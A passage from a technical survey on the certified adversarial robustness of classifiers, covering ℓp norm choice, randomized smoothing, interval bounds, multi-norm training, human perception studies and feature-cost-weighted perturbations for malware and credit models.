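Noise drawn uniformly from a cube gives far worse ℓ∞ certificates than Gaussian noise, even though an ℓ∞ ball is itself a cube. Shifting every input value by a small amount slightly reduces the overlap between the original cube and the shifted one along each of the d dimensions, and these reductions compound. The certified radius is therefore below 2√3σ/d, or 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Kumar and colleagues also found that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on how often a CIFAR-10 network classified noisy images correctly, so the shapes with smaller certified radii did not compensate with higher accuracy.

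These limits are less severe if larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues argued that they do, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 image reduces it to 56 by 56 and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, which exactly offsets the larger √d. Blum and colleagues found this pattern in CIFAR-10. When they enlarged the images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified ℓ∞ accuracy barely changed. But enlarging an image adds no detail, so the result is weak evidence about photographs whose fine detail matters.

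Smoothing can still give good ℓ∞ certificates at small radii on small images. Using noise with σ = 0.12, Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255, compared with at most 54.0% for the non-smoothing methods they listed. At that noise level and 100,000 samples per image, smoothing can't certify a radius above about 2.1/255, so a larger radius would need more noise, which would probably reduce accuracy.

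### Interval bounds and the ℓ∞ box

Interval bound propagation is easiest to use with the ℓ∞ norm. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every input and unit in the network, and carries these limits from layer to layer. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the output of a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The network is certifiably correct if the final lower limit for the right class is above the final upper limits for all the others.

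An ℓ∞ ball is already a set of separate intervals, so the first layer's limits are exact. For a unit with weights w, they lie ε‖w‖₁ above and below its original value, where ‖w‖₁ is again the dual norm. The limits are looser in later layers because the method does not track how the units are related. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This looseness can prevent a valid certificate but cannot produce a false one. Training can reduce it by minimizing a loss calculated from the worst limits instead of the network's actual outputs.

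The method fits ℓ2 poorly. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 extends 0.5 from the centre along every axis. On CIFAR-10, the box's corners are 27.7 from the centre, and it allows every input value to change simultaneously by half its range. No useful classifier could resist all the perturbations in this box, although the ℓ2 attacker can use only a tiny part of it.

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, work around this by searching for a damaging point within the ℓ2 ball and propagating only a small box around that point through the network. The box doesn't cover the whole ball, so the training loss is no longer a proven bound, and a separate verifier has to certify the network afterwards. They still list the box as a limitation of their ℓ2 method because it adds imprecision.

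### From two norms to the norms between them

Croce and Hein showed that certificates under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ can sometimes be combined, through the convex hull of the two balls, to give a certificate for every ℓp norm in between. The multi-norm training methods described earlier use the same geometry, but a certificate needs a stricter argument because a neural network is not linear.

A ReLU network is linear in pieces. Around an input x, there is a region with flat faces within which no unit crosses its kink. The network is linear there, so the points in this region that it classifies correctly also form a set with flat faces. This set is convex. If a proof shows that it contains both the ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞, it must contain every mixture of their points. It then also contains an ℓp ball of radius at least

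ε₁^(1/p) × ε∞^(1 − 1/p).

For ℓ2 at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, this radius is the 0.61 calculated earlier, while the largest ℓ2 ball covered by the two original balls alone has radius 0.22.

Two separate certificates that cover only the two balls are not enough, because a network could classify every point in both balls correctly and still fail at a point halfway between a corner of one and a corner of the other. The method therefore depends on how the proof works as well as on the radii it establishes.

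The radii that current methods certify also limit the benefit. Jiang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at radii of 1 for ℓ1 (rather than 12), 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. At these radii the hull guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.18, so it can't replace a separate ℓ2 certificate.

### Certified training for several norms

Jiang and colleagues adapted multi-norm adversarial training to certificates. All their methods train on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and the tests also include ℓ1. Three methods combine the two losses by adding them, by taking the larger one, or by using each on half of the batch. Two more build on these with bound alignment, a penalty like RAMP's for differences between the certified class margins under the two norms. The method that trains from scratch also uses updates from ordinary training, as RAMP does.

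The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer convolutional network. Here union accuracy is the share of images certified under all three norms.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Sum of losses | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
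| Larger loss | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Half the batch each | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| Alignment, from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Alignment, fine-tuned | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Training under a single norm gave almost no union guarantee. The fine-tuned network gained 25.8 points over ℓ∞ training, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by 11.6 points. On MNIST, union accuracy rose from 38.5% with ℓ∞ training to 70.5% with alignment from scratch. The extra techniques do not always help. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, simply splitting the batch did best, with 23.5%, compared with 22.4% for alignment from scratch and 12.9% for ℓ∞ training.

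Some images in the ℓ2 row may withstand attack despite the zero, because a verifier can fail to prove robustness that exists. The public ℓ2-trained networks in *Adversarial Frontiers* kept some accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of the same size. Those networks came from different training methods, so the comparison can't show how much of the zero here reflects a real lack of robustness rather than a failure to prove it. The possibility of such failures is why certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can rank training norms differently.

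Jiang and colleagues also certified their CIFAR-10 networks against changes not used in training. Across small rotations, shears and changes of scale, contrast and brightness, average certified accuracy was 28.1% with ℓ∞ training, 12.2% with ℓ2 training and 34.9% with training on the sum of both losses. Against an attacker who can replace any 2 by 2 square of pixels, certified accuracy was 0% for both single-norm networks and 16.0% for a network trained by splitting the batch between the two norms.

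## Evidence from human perception and real attackers

Attack tests and certificates both evaluate robustness within a norm ball chosen in advance. That choice would be easier to justify if people didn't notice changes within the ball, or if real attackers stayed inside it. Studies with human judges show that no simple norm matches perception closely, and many attackers have little reason to keep their changes small under any norm. When individual features have meanings, such as income or file size, a designer can replace the norm with a measure that reflects how hard each feature is to change.

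### What people notice

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether images inside an Lp-ball around an original still look like the same thing to people. They recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives each group's average accuracy.

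| Data set and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the last group of digits by hand, changing about 35 pixels in each. The network attack changed slightly more pixels but left the digits easy to read, so the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how a digit looks. In an earlier test with 184 participants, Papernot and colleagues found that recognition fell sharply once their ℓ0 attack changed more than about 14% of the features. People could still recognize digits after so many changes because the attack chose pixels to mislead a network.

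The CIFAR-10 results are less decisive because the radii are large. The ℓ2 radius of 6 is twelve times the usual size, and the ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about three times the usual size. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds.

People can also overlook changes that are large under every norm. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), 93 online workers saw for two seconds an original photograph beside a version whose pixels had moved slightly, then picked the more realistic one. They chose the altered version 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a similar test with 598 workers, who chose recoloured images 47.6% of the time and images with altered textures 43.3%.

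#### A test of every norm at once

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. The study covered ten kinds of change and used data from the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks.

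If a norm matched perception, all just-noticeable changes to a photograph would have the same size under it. Two of the changes to the cat brightened or darkened a rectangle in the middle of the picture. The table gives the median change per colour value at which participants noticed each rectangle, and the sizes that follow from it. (The ℓ3 norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes.)

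| Rectangle | Noticed at | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ3 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 12 pixels | 35 levels | 10,080 | 594 | 231 | 35 |
| 101 by 101 pixels | 12 levels | 367,236 | 2,099 | 375 | 12 |

People noticed the large rectangle at about a third of the change per value than the small one needed, so ℓ∞ is wrong by a factor of 2.9. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had called ℓ∞ a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" because people also respond to the number of pixels that change. But ℓ1 is wrong by a factor of 36 and ℓ2 by a factor of 3.5, because both give that number too much weight here. The ℓ3 norm is wrong by a factor of 1.6, and it also fit the whole experiment best.

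Where a change falls in an image also affects how easily people notice it. When 288 red values changed at random places in the cat picture, the median participant noticed once each value had changed by 62 levels. When the 288 values were around the cat's eyes, the median was 37 levels. Every ℓp norm gives the same size to two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount, so none can account for this difference. The study is limited because it used three photographs and participants could always return to the original, which a real inspector may never have seen.

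Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. About half of these did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception.

#### Perceptual measures without people

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, used two automatic measures in place of human judges to estimate how different two images look. LPIPS compares the internal activations that the images produce in a neural network, and SSIM compares their local brightness, contrast and structure. An ℓ∞ attack that changed each pixel value by up to eight levels reduced a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network to 36.1% accuracy. When the attack could also move pixels by up to 0.4 of a pixel's width, accuracy fell to 22.8%, even though the altered images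 were closer to the originals by both measures.

People might not agree with that rating. In *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, Bezirganyan (2023) concluded that LPIPS could not be used to compare ℓp attacks with attacks based on Wasserstein distance. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, SSIM and a distance based on another network's activations also failed to match human judgements.

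### Changing the true class inside the ball

A robust model gives every image in a norm ball the same label, which is a mistake if some of those images belong to another class.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) used this problem to argue against ℓ2 on MNIST. One of its examples is a 7 and a 9 that differ by 19.9 under ℓ1, 3.21 under ℓ2 and 0.996 under ℓ∞. The image halfway between them is 9.95 from each under ℓ1 and about 1.6 from each under ℓ2. These distances are within the radii of 10 and 2 that Tramèr and Boneh used, so under either norm no classifier can be robust on both digits at those radii. Under ℓ∞ the halfway image is 0.498 from each digit, well outside the usual radius of 0.3. Goodfellow added that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples.

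*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) showed that large ℓ∞ balls on MNIST have the same fault. An automated method made 100 altered digits for each norm by borrowing from nearby digits of another class. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, trying to change their class. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

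| Permitted change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |

The researchers then tested a network certified to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples, but it agreed with the human evaluators on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade examples. The certificate is mathematically correct, but its accuracy guarantee holds only if the digit's true label stays the same throughout the ball.

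Adversarial training made networks more likely to miss changes that alter a digit's class for people. Among the ℓ∞ examples of radius 0.3 whose class had changed for people, an ordinary network matched the new label in 33% of cases and an ℓ∞-trained network in none. Among the ℓ0 examples, the ordinary network matched 80%, the ℓ∞-trained network 56% and the ℓ2-trained network 27%. Training under ℓ2 had made the network ignore concentrated changes that altered the digit. Training against attacks on influential features risks the same problem, because some of those features help determine the true class.

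A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a program could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

#### Evidence at the customary radius

MNIST radii are unusually large, so attacks could make the original label wrong much less often on photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and the best reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. From a small human study of the images that fooled it, they estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of all attacked images, so people would score about 90%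 on the same test. If all of these images were among the 26% that the network got wrong, they accounted for more than a third of its errors.

This estimate depends on separating changed images from ordinary labelling mistakes, since Sharif and colleagues' participants mislabelled 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The images also came from attacks on a robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. However, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), perturbations made with ordinary networks biased hurried participants towards the class the attack had targeted.

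Designers can therefore use human judgements to help set the largest sensible radius for each norm, but not to choose the norm, because an attacker may not care whether people notice the perturbation.

### What attackers do

An attacker needs an imperceptible change only if someone might compare the input with the original or inspect it very closely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that many attackers don't face such scrutiny. A spammer, for example, needs a message that passes the filter and still persuades its readers, who never see an earlier version. Sharif and colleagues mention a disguised traveller at an airport, where guards can stop anyone whose disguise they notice. Even this attacker only has to look like an ordinary traveller, and doesn't have to match a particular photograph to within a few intensity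 levels at each pixel.

Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a system where those rules would apply. They did not ask researchers to study only attacks that have already happened.

#### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a pattern, often a printed sticker, that covers a small part of a scene and can have any colours. Kang and colleagues list stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects among the attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically. The attacker doesn't try to hide the patch, but people may take it for decoration or litter.

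The ℓ1 norm fits a very small patch best of the usual norms. A 2×2-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image replaces 12 colour values, so it always fits within the usual ℓ1 radius of 12, but it can far exceed the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii.

The fit soon gets worse as patches grow. A 5 by 5 pixel patch can have an ℓ1 size of 75, and an ℓ1 ball that large also lets the attacker shift every value in the image by six levels. A model trained on the whole ball would therefore have to resist far more than patches. A designer who expects patches would do better to train against an attacker that can replace any small square but can't change the rest of the image.

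#### Attackers without gradients

There is little direct evidence about attacks on deployed systems. Apruzzese and co-authors brought together researchers from universities and industry for the paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the group could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the same group's view that simple, blind changes to traffic are more practical than gradient attacks against network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for break-ins. Outsiders normally can't see such a detector's gradients or query it.

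Failing to find these attackers is weak evidence that none exist, since a successful attacker has good reason to stay hidden. It also doesn't show which features real attackers change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, tests them against the detector and keeps the best. This is similar to a gradient attack but searches less efficiently, and the attacker can discover influential features by trial and error. An attacker who can't test changes against the detector would have to rely on luck or knowledge of the field.

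### Is a norm ball still a useful test?

The personal essay *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* compares work on norm balls to searching for a lost key under a streetlight because the light is better there. Even when researchers prove that a model has no failures inside the ball, attackers find them just outside it. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that pursuing robustness within ℓp balls may be an "inherently futile" way to achieve robustness against arbitrary attacks.

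Supporters of norm balls reply that a test doesn't have to resemble a real attack to be informative. A norm ball is precisely defined, so different groups can run the same test and compare results. Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" data set, but they find the lack of a strong defence for it worrying because it suggests that much larger models may be impractical to protect.

The reply is convincing about failures at small radii. If a network changes its answer when a perturbed picture of a horse still looks exactly like one, it is relying on something other than what people see, whether or not anyone would attack it this way. Passing is much weaker evidence, since the model may still fail against a sticker or a slight rotation. At large radii, passing may even be a fault, as it was for the certified MNIST network. The reply also justifies testing under any norm whose ball preserves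 the true class, so it gives no reason to prefer ℓ∞ to ℓ2 or ℓ1.

### When features have meanings and costs

Human perception is no guide to choosing a norm for financial records or file properties. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes ℓp limits outside image recognition as a somewhat arbitrary restriction on the attacker. In its network-traffic experiments, it adds limits based on the feature values observed for each class, such as the usual range of packet rates.

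Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, built knowledge about features into adversarial training. They replaced the usual limit ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε,

where Ω is a matrix. In the simplest case, Ω gives each feature a weight, and a larger weight means that the attacker can change the feature less. The researchers tried several ways of choosing Ω:

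- **Importance:** features that are more strongly correlated with the label, or contribute more to the model's output, can change more.
- **A mask:** only the features that known attacks can alter may change.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** a change costs less if it follows the usual correlations in the data.

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Raising both by 1 has a Mahalanobis length of 1.05. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 has a length of 3.16, although both changes have the same Euclidean length. In credit data, changing an applicant's age therefore has a greater Mahalanobis length if the number of dependents doesn't change to match.

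#### Tests on malware, credit and spam

The main experiment used EMBER, a public data set with 2,381 features for each Windows program and 600,000 labelled training examples. Erdemir and colleagues perturbed only the malicious examples in training, because attackers have no need to disguise harmless programs. They chose the radii so that the perturbations had about the same average Euclidean length across all methods.

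They then tested the networks on 9,000 adversarial examples from attacks that altered the programs themselves. These attacks added bytes to a file without changing what the program did, and they affected only three groups of features. Every non-uniform method detected more of the altered malware than uniform ℓ2 training did, at every budget tested. The researchers treated the mask, which was limited to those three groups, as the best case. Mahalanobis distance based on harmless programs came closest to it at all but one budget.

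Non-uniform training also did better on malicious PDF files, credit risk and spam accounts. The PDF data had 110,841 examples with 135 features each, and the attack could add, remove and swap objects in a file. These results are valuable because the test attacks came from other work and did not follow the norm used in training.

The gains may not have come from dividing the perturbation differently among features. The training attack, as the paper describes it, follows the ordinary gradient and then shrinks all the changes by the same factor if their weighted size is too large. On a linear loss, the perturbation would have the same direction as in uniform training, and only its length could differ. The mask avoids this problem because it keeps some features fixed.

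#### An influential feature that is hard to change

A feature that strongly influences a detector may be hard for an attacker to change. Erdemir and colleagues note that some Android malware can't work without permission to use the phone's location, so the attacker has to keep that permission.

Suppose the first feature in the earlier four-feature example, where the gradient is g = (3, 1, 1, 1), is a borrower's income, which the lender verifies. The attacker can make any change δ that satisfies w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂² + w₃δ₃² + w₄δ₄² ≤ 1, where a larger wᵢ makes feature i harder to change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to gᵢ/wᵢ and raises the loss by √(Σgᵢ²/wᵢ).

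| Weight on feature 1 (others 1) | Best perturbation | Rise in loss | Share from feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.87, 0.29, 0.29, 0.29) | 3.46 | 75% |
| 9 | (0.17, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) | 2.00 | 25% |
| Infinite | (0, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 1.73 | 0% |

Feature 1, verified income, is the most influential feature, but its weight of 9 makes it change the least. If the designer instead assumed that important features are easier to change and gave feature 1 a weight of 1/9, it would account for 96% of the attacker's gain. Training would then prepare the model mainly for changes to verified income.

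The cost also determines which model is most robust. The next table gives the worst mean squared error that an attacker with the same shared budget of 0.25 can cause in each of the three earlier regression models. These models made identical predictions on their training data, with a mean squared error of 1.

| Weight on feature 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
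| 1 | 4 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 3.54 |
| Infinite | 1 | 2.05 | 3.48 |

The compromise was best when the features were equally hard to change, but relying on the first feature alone is safer when that feature is much harder to change. Sinha and colleagues' attacker, who perturbs influential features more, is therefore realistic only if those features are not much harder to change than the others.

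### Learning the cost from data

Designers rarely know the cost of changing every feature. Earlier work on Wasserstein balls took the transport cost as given. In *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017) proposed learning it from data, so that the data determine the shape of the ball as well as its centre. A follow-up, *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), also uses robust optimisation to calibrate the learned cost.

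The follow-up paper's stated aim is to improve performance on new data, not to predict an attacker's expenses. How much features vary can be estimated from ordinary data, but how hard they are to fake cannot. If incomes vary widely among borrowers, a large change in income counts as a small Mahalanobis distance, even when the lender checks every payslip.

Records of real attacks would be more useful. A security company with copies of a malicious program from before and after its author evaded a detector could count the features that changed and measure each change. With enough pairs, it could test whether ℓ1, ℓ2 or a weighted cost describes the changes best. But the records would reflect the detectors attackers faced at the time, and attackers might spread their changes across more features if a new detector resisted concentrated changes. Facts about what attackers cannot alter, such as a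 permission the malware needs to work, are a safer basis for training because they remain true when the detector changes.
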